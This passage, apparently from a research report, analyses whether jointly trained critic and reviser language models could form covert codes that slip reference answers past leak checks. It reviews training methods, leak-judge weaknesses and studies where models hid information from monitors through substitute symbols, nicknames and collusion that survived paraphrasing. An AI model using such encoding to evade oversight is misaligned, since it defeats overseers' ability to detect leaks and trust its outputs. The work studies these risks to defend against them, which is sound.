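Three of these obstacles combine into one condition. If training applies the drift penalty to every problem, a small correlation grows only when:

(1 − h)(2k − 1) > 2β

If honest diagnosis solves 80% of problems and β is 0.05, a critic that guesses correctly 90% of the time gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This exceeds 0.10, so the code grows. A critic that guesses correctly 70% of the time gives 0.08, which is below 0.10, so the correlation fades.

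The argument also has requirements that the inequality leaves out. Openly leaking the answer must earn less reward than encoding it, or the critic will just state it. Both models must keep trying alternatives. The reviser must also learn from revisions it writes with the critique in its prompt. Kim and colleagues' training doesn't meet the last requirement, although the reviser's responses to critiques may still shift as a side effect.

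The pattern must also hold across problems. The phrase "check carefully" is a useful signal only if it goes with odd answers in geometry as well as in counting, or if the reviser can tell which rule applies. Codes for parity or the position of a multiple-choice option carry over easily, but the right design for a program is specific to that program. Encoding it would need a richer shared vocabulary, and the model above gives no reason to expect one to form quickly.

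Reducing each model to a single number also ignores that, in a language model, an update that makes "check carefully" more likely also changes the probability of many other phrases. Those side effects could wipe out a slight correlation before the reviser responds to it. They could also spread the correlation over dozens of word choices, each too weak to notice, which together give the reviser more information than any one phrase could.

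## Which published training methods leave room for such a channel?

A covert channel requires a critic that has information to send and a reviser that can learn to read it. Whether a training method leaves room for one therefore depends mostly on whether the critic sees the reference answer and whether training updates the reviser on prompts that contain the critique.

Seeing the answer gives the critic something to send, and updates with the critique in the prompt let the reviser learn to read it.

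Five recent methods cover most of the possible combinations. HiLL (Xia and colleagues) trains a hint writer together with the model that reads the hints. *ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to play both roles. ECHO, from *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), trains a separate critic and reviser on tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments. The other two are *ProCrit* and *Critique-RL*.

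| Method | What the critic sees besides the problem and draft | Does training update the reviser with the critique in its prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| HiLL, Xia and colleagues | The reference solution | Yes, in the same step as the critic |
| ECHO, Li and colleagues | The draft's score | Yes, in the same step as the critic |
| *ProCrit* | Nothing | Yes, after the critic's own training |
| ICRL, Lin and colleagues | That the draft failed | No, training removes the critique first |
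| *Critique-RL* | Nothing | Only before the critic's reinforcement learning |

The answer to both questions is yes only for HiLL. The answer to the second is no for methods that keep the reviser frozen throughout training, such as those of Xie and colleagues and Polezhaev and colleagues.

The table doesn't show that in HiLL, ICRL and ECHO, the reviser attempts the problem from scratch, with the critique but not the draft in its prompt. A code that depends on the draft, such as "two options further on", can't work unless the critique also repeats the relevant part of the draft. For a fair test, an outside reader should get the same prompt as the reviser.

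A critic without the reference answer can also have information that the reviser lacks. One of ICRL's tasks is to put a hot potato in the fridge of a simulated house. If the first attempt located a potato but didn't heat it, the critic has the potato's location, while the second attempt starts from the beginning. The critic could pass the location on openly or in code.

### HiLL: the closest match

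In HiLL, the reviser first makes eight attempts at each problem. If all eight fail, GRPO has nothing to learn from, so the critic reads the problem, one of the failed attempts and the reference solution, and writes four candidate hints. The reviser then makes eight new attempts with each hint in its prompt.

Training then updates both models. The critic learns from the rewards its four hints earned. If the best-scoring hint earned a positive reward, the eight attempts made with it replace the eight failures in the reviser's update. The hint stays in the prompt during this update, which trains the reviser directly to use it.

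The penalty of −0.2 for leaks also applies to hints that break the required format or make the prompt too long. Any other hint earns

R = [1 − pₕ⁸ − (1 − pₕ)⁸] × exp(−r / 0.3)

where pₕ is the share of the eight hinted attempts that succeed and r is hint reliance per token, as before. The part in square brackets is the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures, which is what GRPO needs. It is 0 if no attempt succeeds, 0.66 for one success, 0.90 for two and 0.99 for four. Then it falls again, reaching 0 when all eight succeed.

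In HiLL, a hint that always works earns no reward, even if it passes the leak check, whereas in the previous section's toy model a complete code earned the most. The critic's reward is highest when about half of the attempts succeed, and two successes already earn nine-tenths of the maximum. The reward can therefore favour a partial code, but it gives the critic no incentive to complete it.

The other factor in the reward comes from a theorem. Total hint reliance is at least log(pₕ/p), where p is the success rate without the hint, and rearranging this gives

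p ≥ pₕ × exp(−hint reliance)

If half of the hinted attempts succeed, the reviser must succeed without the hint at least 25% of the time when reliance is 0.69, but only at least 0.3% of the time when reliance is 5.

Because the reward divides reliance by length, the critic would still keep 97% of its reward in that second case if the solution were 500 tokens long.

Halving the reward for the code that settles whether the answer is 66 or 67, again in a 500-token solution, would require a much harsher penalty, with 0.002 in place of the 0.3 in the formula. An honest hint that raised the success rate from 1% to 50% would then keep at most 2% of its reward. Xia and colleagues saw a milder form of this trade-off in their experiments, where a stricter penalty left fewer hints that turned eight failures into a mixture of successes and failures.

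The HiLL experiments used two revisers, one based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the other on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The critic started as a different Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The table gives the revisers' average accuracy, in per cent, on mathematics benchmarks they attempted without hints.

| Training | Llama reviser | Qwen reviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 |
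| GRPO without hints | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

The differences of 0.9 and 1.5 points between the last two rows are modest, especially since each HiLL figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run. Still, HiLL beat ordinary GRPO with both revisers. If the hints had worked mainly as a code, the revisers would have learned little that they could use without the hints. Much of the hints' effect was therefore probably ordinary teaching, though a code could have accounted for some of the successes during training.

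The check for leaks is harder to assess. The prompt forbids the critic to reveal the final answer, "any specific numerical values" or computed intermediate steps, but the paper doesn't explain how the training detects violations and gives no leak rate.

One of its own examples suggests that the check is loose, because a hint that reveals the result of an early step in the solution still reached the reviser. The trapezoid hint puts the final result "just above 25" and also describes a triangle with sides of 14, 12 and 10. The problem gives the 14 and the 10, but the solver has to compute the 12 as the difference between the parallel sides, 33 and 21.

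HiLL meets most of the conditions for a covert channel. The critic has the full solution, detected leaks reduce its reward, the reviser trains with the hints in its prompt, and nothing penalises the reviser for drifting from its starting model. Choosing the best hint may also help a code develop, because the reviser then trains mostly on hints it already responds to, which would reinforce an accidental correlation.

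The choice of problems limits what a short code can achieve. Raising the success rate from 1% to 50% takes at least 5.6 bits, and a convention for odd and even answers carries at most one. Even so, by doubling the success rate from 1% to 2%, one bit would raise the hint's expected reward from about 0.05 to 0.10, ignoring the reliance penalty.

HiLL also treats some problems as unsolved even though the reviser can sometimes solve them. A reviser that solves a problem 25% of the time will still fail eight times in a row about 10% of the time. A single bit of information about the answer could then raise the reviser's success rate to 50%.

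Removing the hints after training prevents a code from misleading anyone who uses the finished reviser, because there is no feedback to misread. A code can still form during training, because the reward for a hint depends on hinted attempts, and only the weak reliance penalty depends on how the reviser would do alone. The protection would disappear if someone kept the hint writer and used it as a critic.

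### ICRL: taking the critique out of the update

ICRL also aims for a reviser that can work without feedback, but uses a different method. The model attempts a problem. If it fails, the same model is given a different prompt and writes a critique of the failed attempt. It then tries again with the critique in its prompt. In the main experiments, it gets one retry.

The critic earns 1 if the retry succeeds. Otherwise it earns the change in score between the two attempts, which is zero on tasks that score only success or failure. The reward doesn't penalize leaking an answer, but the critic doesn't have the reference answer.

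The difference from HiLL comes in the reviser's update. Lin and colleagues remove the critique from the prompt and train the model as though it had written the successful retry from the problem alone. They also give each token of the retry a weight:

w = π(token | problem, earlier tokens) / π(token | problem, critique, earlier tokens)

Here π is the probability that the model assigned to the token when it wrote the retry, first without and then with the critique. The weight cannot exceed 2. A token that the model would have written without the critique has a weight near 1, and one that depended heavily on the critique has a weight near 0.

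Suppose the model always writes 67 after reading the critique. If it would write 67 half the time without the critique, the token "67" gets a weight of 0.5. If it would do so only 1% of the time, the weight is 0.01. HiLL averages over the whole solution, so a code that changes one token barely changes the average, whereas ICRL applies the discount directly to the token that the code changed.

However, removing the critique matters more than the weight. The update teaches the model that 67 is the answer to this problem but doesn't reward it for connecting 67 with anything in the critique, so the reviser gets no direct practice in reading a code. Kim and colleagues' training has the same property.

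The critic has no such protection. Its reward doesn't depend on w, so the critic earns the full 1 even if the retry succeeded only because of the critique. It can therefore still learn to exploit any association the reviser already has, much as it could with a frozen partner.

Shared weights might still let the reviser learn the code. When training makes the critic more likely to write "check carefully" for odd answers, it changes the same weights that the reviser uses to read the phrase, so learning to write the code might carry over to reading it.

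The toy model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. It described the critic's habit as a and the reviser's as b, both starting at 0.55. Suppose that whenever training raises a, the shared weights raise b by a fraction f of the same amount. The critic's habit can rise by 0.45 before it reaches 1, so the success rate ends at

0.55 + 0.45f

With no carry-over, this is 55%, the same as with a frozen reviser. It is 64% if f is 0.2, and 100% if learning to write the code teaches the model to read it equally well. Shared weights therefore reopen the route only to the extent that this carry-over occurs, which ICRL's experiments don't measure. Shared weights may also give the pair a head start, since a network that associates a phrase with odd numbers when writing may well do so when reading.

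One ICRL experiment comes close to testing for a private code. Lin and colleagues kept the trained reviser but replaced its critic with larger models that had not trained with it. The table shows how often the reviser succeeded on household tasks and in a simulated online shop.

| Critic | Household tasks | Online shop | Average critique length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 76.0% | – |
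| ICRL's own, 8 billion parameters | 95.0% | 78.5% | 57 and 94 |
| Outside model, 20 billion | 95.0% | 79.0% | 922 and 975 |
| Outside model, 32 billion | 94.5% | 80.0% | 527 and 418 |

Feedback from the outside critics helped the reviser about as much as feedback from its own critic. This would be expected if the reviser reads critiques as ordinary language. But the outside critics are larger and wrote far more, so better advice could have made up for the lack of a private code. Testing whether ICRL's short critiques contain such a code would require giving them to other revisers.

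The weights are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Their average was below 1 early in training and then rose, so retries came to depend less on the critique. But an average over tokens can't rule out a short code. If one token in 500 had a weight of 0.5 and the rest had a weight of 1, the average would still be 0.999.

ICRL did well at training a reviser to work alone. With the larger of its two models, accuracy on mathematics averaged 75.3%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 73.3% for a method that also trains on critiques but doesn't train the critic. The critic remained useful after training. In the online shop, success rose from 76% on the first attempt to over 83.5% by the third round. So ICRL's critiques, unlike HiLL's hints, may still be used after training, when people might rely on them as explanations.

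The strongest reason to doubt that ICRL produces a large covert code is that the critic has little to send on mathematics problems. It is the same network that just failed the problem, and it has no solution to consult. It has more to send on household or shopping tasks, where it has access to the first attempt and the reviser doesn't.

### Three critics without the reference answer

Unlike ICRL, ECHO gives its reviser practice at revising from critiques. The reviser makes one attempt, an outside scorer grades it, and the critic sees the score and writes eight critiques. The reviser then makes a new attempt for each critique, with that critique in its prompt. The critic and the reviser have separate weights, and ECHO uses the results to update both in the same step. A penalty discourages each from drifting too far from its starting model.

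The critic's reward depends on the score before the critique, s₀, and after it, s₁:

reward = ln[(1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁)]

This makes an improvement worth more when the score is already high. Going from 0.9 to 1 earns 0.69, about seven times as much as going from 0 to 0.1. Li and colleagues chose this to encourage the critic to find subtle flaws in good attempts. But it also gives the most reward for improving attempts that are already nearly right, where a small amount of hidden information could be enough to correct them.

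They also checked whether the reviser followed the critiques. Another language model read the original attempt, the critique and the new attempt, and judged whether the new attempt fixed the problem named in the critique. In the online shop, excluding unclear cases, the share judged to have fixed it rose from 75% early in training to 95% late. In the science simulator, it rose from 75% to 90%. Most revisions therefore followed the visible advice, though a reviser could follow that advice and also read a code in the same text.

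A second comparison shows that the critiques caused most of the improvement. Late in training, second attempts at the online shopping task improved on the first by 7.5 points with a critique and by 0.2 points without one. Giving the same critiques to a reviser that was not trained with the critic would show how much of that gain came from their ordinary meaning.

*ProCrit* trains its two models in turn, critic first, and presents this as a way to avoid the instability of two models adapting to each other at once. Training in turn is weak protection against a code. In the toy model, once the critic has reached a = 1 with a frozen reviser, the reviser's gradient is ten times as steep as the critic's was, and the reviser completes the code in only five updates.

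ProCrit's task, however, gives the critic little reason to use a covert channel. The reviser decides whether a post is sarcastic, so there are only two possible answers. If the critic makes it clear that the draft is wrong, the reviser and anyone else who reads the feedback can tell which answer is right. A hidden signal would add little to this. The critic also doesn't see the correct label, so it can pass on only its own judgement.

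*Critique-RL* leaves the least room for a covert channel of the three. It first trains the reviser to act on critiques, using 12,000 examples, then keeps the reviser fixed while training the critic with reinforcement learning.

When the critic's reward depended only on the reviser's answers, some critics became too reluctant to suggest changes and others too eager. The full method therefore also rewards the critic for correctly stating in its critique whether the draft is right. This encourages accurate verdicts, but it doesn't limit how the critic words the rest of the critique.

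### How well do leak checks work?

HiLL gives no leak rate, but *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen with and without a penalty. In that study, a tutor model was trained to help a student model, whose weights stayed fixed, through mathematics problems in conversation. After each conversation, the tutor's reward was the share of the student's final attempts that were correct, minus a penalty if a judge model rejected the conversation.

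The judge had two instructions, one for spotting leaked answers and one for assessing helpfulness. It applied each twice, and a single rejection triggered the penalty. For the final evaluation, a different judge model counted leaks in conversations about 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Conversations with a leak | Gain in the student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 11.3 points |
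| Trained with no penalty | 89.5% | 36.2 points |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 points |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 points |
| Penalty of 1.0 | 18.4% | 24.7 points |
| Penalty of 1.25 | 15.1% | 29.1 points |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 points |

Training for the student's success alone roughly tripled the rate of leaks, which supports and quantifies Polezhaev and colleagues' observation that critics drift towards handing over solutions. The penalty reduced leaks substantially but unevenly. With a penalty of 0.5, a leak that guaranteed success still earned a reward of 0.5, as much as honest tutoring that worked half the time. With a penalty of 1.5, a leak that the judge caught earned less than a conversation that taught the student nothing.

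The last row also shows that the judge missed most of the help. The flagged leaks could explain at most 5.4 of the 21.2 points, even if each had turned certain failure into certain success. At least 15.8 points came from conversations in which the second judge saw no leak.

Good tutoring may explain all of that. The judge may also have missed some vague leaks, or the student may have picked up cues it already responded to. But a new private convention between tutor and student is unlikely, because the student wasn't being trained and so couldn't learn one. The same figures would have been harder to interpret if the student had been training too.

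The answer filter in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* is simpler because it only checks whether feedback contains the answer. Its weak point is that it allows feedback to include an answer that already appears in the student's own solution.

The exception makes sense because a critic often has to quote the student's work, but it also lets the critic leak the answer. Suppose the student has worked out both 66 and 67 and can't choose between them, so one bit from the critic is enough to settle it. The filter would let through "67 is the right one" because 67 already appears in the solution.

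A judge model would catch that remark, and a good one might also catch "just above 25". It could not detect the code in "check carefully" from a single critique, because the phrase is sensible advice whether the answer is odd or even. The judge would have to compare many critiques with the answers to their problems and notice that the phrase appears more often when the answer is odd. The leak checks in HiLL and in the tutoring study assess one hint or one conversation at a time, so a critic and reviser could pass every check and still have a code.

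## Have models trained together developed private codes?

No published experiment appears to have trained a critic and a reviser together and then searched the critiques for a hidden code. The evidence comes from related systems, most of them simpler. In some, jointly trained models came to share meanings that outsiders missed, but in another, joint training left the messages almost empty. We can only infer from these cases what a present-day critic and reviser would do.

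### Checks on critics and hint writers

Kim and colleagues trained a critic and a reviser in alternation, which is the closest example among working systems. They did not look for a private code, but they ran two comparisons that one could have affected. In the first, the same reviser rewrote the same drafts on a writing benchmark, and only the feedback varied. Drafts improved by an average of 2.78 points when the reviser read the trained critic's comments on them, 1.01 with generic advice, 0.97 with no feedback, and 0.55 with the critic's comments on a different draft.

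The critic's comments therefore contained information specific to each draft. That information could have been an honest diagnosis or a code, since shuffling the critiques would make either one useless.

Three critics were trained from the same starting model, each for a different reviser. One of those revisers, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, then learned from revisions guided by each critic. Its score rose by 3.63 points with its own critic, 2.75 with the critic trained for a smaller Qwen model, and 2.29 with the critic trained for a small Llama model.

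The matching critic's advantage more likely comes from advice suited to the reviser's level than from a private code, although a private code would also produce this kind of advantage. The revisers' weights stayed fixed while these critics learned, so no pair could have developed a convention together. The scores also measure what the reviser later wrote without any critique.

In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) did look for hidden answers, but in hints written for models whose weights stayed fixed. Their hint writer is a small model that reads an image and a multiple-choice question and writes a short hint for a larger model. It first learned to imitate successful hints that GPT-5 had written after seeing the correct answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for hints that led three larger models to correct their mistakes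 without changing answers that were already right.

To test whether the hints gave away the answer, the researchers trained small classifiers to pick the correct option from the text of the four options, with or without the hint. The classifiers never saw the image or the question. They were right 25–27% of the time without the hint and 22–30% with it, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

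No confidence interval for the classifiers' accuracy extended above 38%. A full bit of information about the correct option would have raised accuracy to about 50%, so the classifiers can't have found that much. They could have missed a weaker signal, or one whose meaning depends on the image or the question.

The hint writer also doesn't see the answer when it writes, so it had less to pass on covertly than a critic that has the answer, and the larger models had no chance to learn a code. A result close to chance is therefore expected. The same test would be far more informative on a jointly trained pair.

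### Ordinary captions with a private meaning

The best demonstration that well-formed English can acquire a private meaning uses much simpler networks. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) had two networks, a speaker and a listener, play a guessing game with clip-art scenes. Both networks are shown two scenes, but only the speaker is given the target's identity. The speaker sends a message, the listener picks a scene, and both are rewarded if the pick is right. Picking at random would succeed half the time.

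The researchers tested each speaker with the listener that had trained alongside it and with people. These are some of the success rates on the harder pairs of scenes:

| Speaker | With its trained listener | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a language from 100 meaningless symbols | 98% | 50% |
| Writes captions, with no training on the game | 77% | 78% |
| Writes captions, then trains on the game | 82% | 62% |
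| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original captions | 79% | 69% |
| Learns captions and the game together | 94% | 71% |
| Picks from 20 machine-written captions | 92% | 81% |
| Picks from 20, using its own model of the listener | 83% | 86% |

The speaker with the most freedom did best with its own listener and was useless to people, but nobody would mistake its messages for ordinary text. The speaker that learned captions and the game together is a milder case, with a gap of 23 points, though its English was visibly odd, as in "mike is jenny on the the tent". The drift penalty cut the gap from 20 points to 10 for the speaker that learned to write captions before training on the game. Joint training did not always favour the trained partner, since people did slightly better than the listener with the speaker in the last row.

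To rule out faulty English as an explanation, Lazaridou and colleagues then restricted the speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene. Every message was fluent and true, and the speaker chose only which caption to send. They repeated the training, allowing it to update more of the two networks.

| What could change besides the listener's reading of captions | Trained listener | People | Gap |
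|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% | −4 points |
| Also the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
| Also the listener's image network | 96% | 88% | 8 points |

Eight points is small compared with the 48 points for the invented language, and people still understood most of what the captions conveyed. They gained 38 points over guessing and the listener gained 46, which gives a normalised steganographic gap of about 0.17.

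The speaker could not change the words of the captions, but its choice of caption could carry enough information for a code. A choice among five captions can carry log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and telling two scenes apart takes only one bit. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the listener picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two networks had come to use the sentence for something narrower, such as a yellow hat, or something unrelated to the words, such as a darker image.

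The gap could have grown without a code. A listener that can retrain its image network may become better at telling scenes apart, which would raise its score with any speaker. That can't explain why people's success fell from 92% to 88%, but the fall is small, just under two standard errors if each figure rests on 400 human judgements, as in the main comparison.

A reviser would probably learn a private code less easily than this listener, which learned what captions mean by playing the game. A reviser has already learned English and would have to depart from it. Training also showed the listener which scene was correct, whereas a reviser that learns by reinforcement usually receives only a score for its revision. When there are many possible answers, a low score provides little information about what a phrase in the critique was meant to signal.

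### Language drift

When trained agents depart from human language, researchers call it "language drift". Lazaridou and colleagues describe structural drift, in which messages become ungrammatical, and semantic drift, in which words change what they refer to, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. They also describe pragmatic drift, in which the trained listener takes something from a message that a person would not, even if the message is sound English. A covert answer channel would be a case of pragmatic drift. Checks on fluency and accuracy can't detect this kind of drift, because it can occur even when the messages are human-written captions, which would pass those checks.

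Agents that begin with human language can still drift away from it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents first learned to communicate in a human language, then moved substantially away from it once training rewarded them for a task unrelated to language.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) measure drift in the written reasoning of current language models as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of a model's text from human text. They prove that rewarding correct final answers sets no upper limit on this divergence, whereas training by imitation does.

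The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because the divergence grows without limit if a model almost stops producing just one particular text that people would write. A model could do that and still write clear English.

These experiments bear more directly on critics and revisers. Drift appeared when a model learned tasks that the original model couldn't do. Models trained in separate runs, from the same starting model and on the same data, also developed different language habits. If this carries over, each critic-reviser pair would develop its own conventions. But these were single models reasoning for themselves, and unusual language doesn't necessarily hide anything.

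Models that only talk to each other within a session seem to develop much weaker conventions. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), agents built on multimodal language models could identify images for each other without forming understandings specific to a partner. People shortened their descriptions by the second mention of an image, while the agents hardly did. But the agents had little opportunity to develop shorthand, because they referred to an image only 1.72 times on average before the session ended.

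### Information that an overseer forbids

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that had a reason to hide something, unlike the speaker in the caption game, which was not penalised for being clear. A summarising model has sensitive demographic information that it is not allowed to pass on to a deciding model. But the labels used to score the decisions are biased, so the decisions score better if the information gets through. An overseer checks the text for this information.

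A critic that is given the reference answer and penalised in training for leaking it openly has the same incentives, with the reference answer in place of the demographic information and the revision in place of the decision.

Mathew and colleagues tested two ways of learning. In the first, reinforcement learning changed the weights of the summarising model, and the deciding model also learned from the summaries. In the second, the weights stayed fixed, and the models improved their strategy using the results of earlier attempts, which were included in their prompts. Under both methods, the models developed hidden communication without being instructed to hide anything, and it persisted when another model paraphrased the text before it reached the deciding model. The researchers present this as the first demonstration that such collusion can arise unintentionally from a badly specified reward.

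They then tested oversight and paraphrasing more severely on question-answering and coding tasks, using the method without weight updates to search for strategies that would get past these defences. Neither defence was fully effective.

In this search, a single central learner saw the results of each round, devised a better strategy and gave it to both the sender and the receiver, so the two never had to arrive at the same code by trial and error. A critic and reviser would lack this help. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the defences withstand a deliberate search than of whether joint training creates a code. The experiment with weight updates is more informative on the second question.

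Even there, training may only have amplified an existing link. A model that has information about a person may write about that person slightly differently from the start, and the decider could learn to use the difference. The texts from the end of training were often recognisably related in meaning to the hidden information, and learning tended to be easier on the dataset where that relation seemed stronger.

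In an early version with GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, the researchers trained the sender and receiver one at a time, keeping the other frozen. They found some evidence that the receiver could find a small signal, but the sender made no meaningful progress.

The two-answer model predicts this pattern if the sender starts with a slight lean towards a code and the receiver starts with none, because each side can learn only from the other's habit. The researchers had no good version of this test for the final experiments. Some of those runs stayed at chance before rising suddenly, so a random fluctuation may have started the code in them.

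For a critic, an existing link is a reason for concern rather than reassurance, since it gives joint training something to amplify.

The objection applies more strongly to whether the channel was covert. Other readers can also use a link that rests on ordinary associations. Anwar and colleagues found that an untrained model could use the tone of their loan summaries at least as well as the trained one. Only the same comparison with an outside reader would show whether the summaries in *Hidden in Plain Text* were covert.

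Some of the experiments also had no measure of how well the sender did its original task, so the pair could learn to use text that communicated well but did that task badly. A critic rewarded only for the revision could likewise learn to write text that communicates well to the reviser but is a poor critique.

### Changing the words and keeping the information

The effect of penalising particular words is easiest to see in a single model. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, trained models that reason in writing before they answer. Leaving out a few technical terms, the reward was:

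reward = score for the answer − penalty for forbidden strings in the reasoning

The forbidden strings were words or symbols that the model would normally need for the task. The same model wrote and used the reasoning, so no second model had to learn the code. But a leak check puts the same pressure on a critic, because in both cases the text has to stay useful while its appearance changes.

In multiplication problems, the penalty first applied only to the usual multiplication sign, and the model switched to a word. When the list of penalized terms grew to include such words, the model switched to another symbol. When the list reached about 70 entries, the model used a nearly identical character that the list had missed. These substitutes get past a string check, but anyone reading the text would still recognize the multiplication.

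In another task, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips without naming its sides. It learned to replace each name with a letter that had no obvious connection to it, and the letters differed between runs.

Skaf and colleagues tested whether the model relied on these letters by writing the start of its reasoning for it on 320 problems. When they supplied only the label of the first step, accuracy stayed at 98%. When they added the same code letter every time, accuracy fell to 55–56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

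Only one of the three final runs produced the coin code within six hours, even though the researchers had tried to help by keeping the model's choices varied, penalising very short responses, and introducing the penalties only after the model had begun to learn the task. This supports the earlier argument that a lack of exploration can prevent a code from forming.

In the remaining task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what the characters in a story believed, and training penalised it for using certain names. It learned to use substitutes, including nicknames. Accuracy dipped when the names first disappeared and recovered as the substitutes spread. The model also used substitutes for characters whose names had never appeared in training. A covert channel between a critic and a reviser would need to generalise in this way, because each new problem has a new answer.

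The monitor in these experiments only searched for fixed strings. A person could work out the nicknames, and probably the letters for the coin. The experiments show that models move information into other words when training penalises the obvious ones, but they do not show that a capable reader would be unable to decode it. Schulz and colleagues found that reinforcement learning readily taught a larger model to send hidden messages, including through a scheme it had to invent.

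### When joint training produces no code

Joint training can also leave the messages with almost no content. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) trained a speaker network that sees worked examples of a rule for transforming coloured grids, such as rotating them or swapping two colours. The speaker sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32 to a second network, the executor, which must apply the rule to a new grid without having seen the examples. The symbols have no meaning at the start of training.

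For each set of examples, the speaker tries four messages and learns from how their rewards compare, much as a critic does under GRPO. The executor learns from the correct grid, which is more informative than a reward.

Capone tested the pairs on new rules, each a sequence of three operations whose combined effect had never occurred in training. The table shows how often the executor produced the whole grid correctly.

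| Training | New rules solved |
|---|---|
| Reward, with all rules mixed from the start | 2.3% |
| Reward, with pairs of operations before single ones | 3.2% |
| Reward, with single operations first | 15.8% |
| Reward, all rules mixed, with a bonus for informative messages | 15.0% |
| Executor's errors passed directly back to the speaker | 18.4–19.3% |

When training mixed all the rules from the start, the speaker ended up sending nearly the same message whatever it saw, like a critic that always writes "check carefully". This state sustains itself because an executor that always receives the same message learns to ignore it, and varying the message then earns no reward.

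Starting with single operations prevented the collapse. Capone's explanation is that a constant message does measurably worse at that stage than one that distinguishes the operations, so the speaker never settles on it. The bonus worked about as well without any change to the order of training:

bonus = 0.1 × [H(average of p) − average of H(p)]

Here p is the speaker's probability distribution over the symbols for one set of examples, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is high if the speaker uses many different symbols overall. The second is low if, for each set of examples, the speaker puts nearly all the probability on one symbol. The difference is the mutual information between the examples and the symbol, which is zero if the speaker's choice of symbol doesn't depend on the examples.

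Several other remedies failed. Giving each symbol separate credit for success, adding practice on single operations, and sampling more messages made no difference. Another form of reward doubled the number of different messages for single operations, but the pair still solved only 1.9% of the new rules because the messages carried little information about which rule applied.

Capone also ran a small pilot in which both players were copies of a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters. Training collapsed in all four runs with the rules mixed and in all four that began with single operations. The bonus led to an informative code in seven of the eight saved models that Capone evaluated. These solved 6–8% of new rules, compared with 1.3% for a control. The pilot suggests that reward alone doesn't readily lead language models to develop a code of arbitrary symbols, though larger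 models might behave differently.

A collapse isn't guaranteed either. With a different set of 17 operations, the small networks never collapsed. Capone tried four explanations, but none could predict which sets were at risk.

The codes that did form under reward were coarse. In an experiment with 239 families of rules, the speaker used only about 50 different messages, and a decoder could identify the family from the message 9% of the time, compared with 42% when the executor's errors passed directly back to the speaker. This agrees with Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès's proof that reward learners can settle on codes in which several states share a signal.

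Other models could also learn the successful codes. Capone froze speakers and trained new executors on their messages. With reward-trained speakers that had avoided the collapse, the new executors solved 11–12% of the new rules, compared with about 0.4% when the messages were shuffled. An outsider with enough messages and their correct answers can therefore learn a convention that was at first private to two models.

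A critic is unlikely to collapse as completely as Capone's speaker did, because its words already have meanings and useful diagnosis has to change from one draft to the next. But it could stop varying between equivalent wordings, such as "check carefully" and "look again", and that would protect against a code. A bonus for varied or informative feedback could undo this protection, as could a training schedule that begins with easy problems, even if the designers added them only to improve the critic's advice.

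## Does a frozen, held-out or swapped reviser break the channel?

A private code works only if the reviser can decode it, so one way to attack the channel is to change the reviser. Freezing the reviser, or rotating several of them, changes the critic's training and may stop a code from forming. Testing the finished critic with a held-out reviser, or swapping revisers between two trained pairs, can reveal a code but can't prevent one.

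### Freezing the reviser during training

A reviser whose weights never change can't learn a new meaning for "check carefully". In the two-answer model, success stayed at 55% with a frozen reviser but reached 100% when the pair learned together. The protection ends once the reviser starts training again, so a method that trains the two models in turn, such as *ProCrit*, loses it.

Freezing the reviser doesn't stop open leakage, because it can still copy an answer from the feedback. The reviser also keeps habits from its earlier training, which the critic can exploit. For example, it might tend to choose the smaller of two candidate answers after reading a numbered list. A critic that knows the answer would then earn more reward by writing lists when the smaller candidate is right and plain paragraphs when the larger one is. A person reading the feedback would notice only a change in formatting.

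The 55% limit applies to a single habit, and a reviser may have many. Suppose the reviser starts with even odds between 66 and 67, and ten independent features of a critique's wording can each multiply the odds of the right choice by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Together they would raise the odds to about 7.4 to 1, a success rate of 88%. The features of a real critique are unlikely to combine this neatly, but a low limit on each habit doesn't guarantee a low limit overall.

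In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) similarly note that a fixed listener largely prevents words from changing their meaning, but that a speaker can still learn to exploit "statistical anomalies" in the listener's behaviour. They credit this finding to a 2020 paper by Lazaridou and colleagues, apparently the one on the caption game.

The results of that paper support the remark. After training speakers and listeners together, Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with a frozen listener, which had learned from human captions chosen to tell the two scenes apart. The last column gives the gap between the listener and people when the listener had learned alongside the speaker.

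| Speaker | Frozen listener | People | Gap | Gap with a learning listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes captions, then trains on the game with a drift penalty | 81% | 75% | 6 points | 10 points |
| Learns captions and the game together | 80% | 68% | 12 points | 23 points |
| Picks from 20 machine-written captions | 93% | 86% | 7 points | 11 points |
| Picks from 20, using its own model of the listener | 88% | 87% | 1 point | −3 points |

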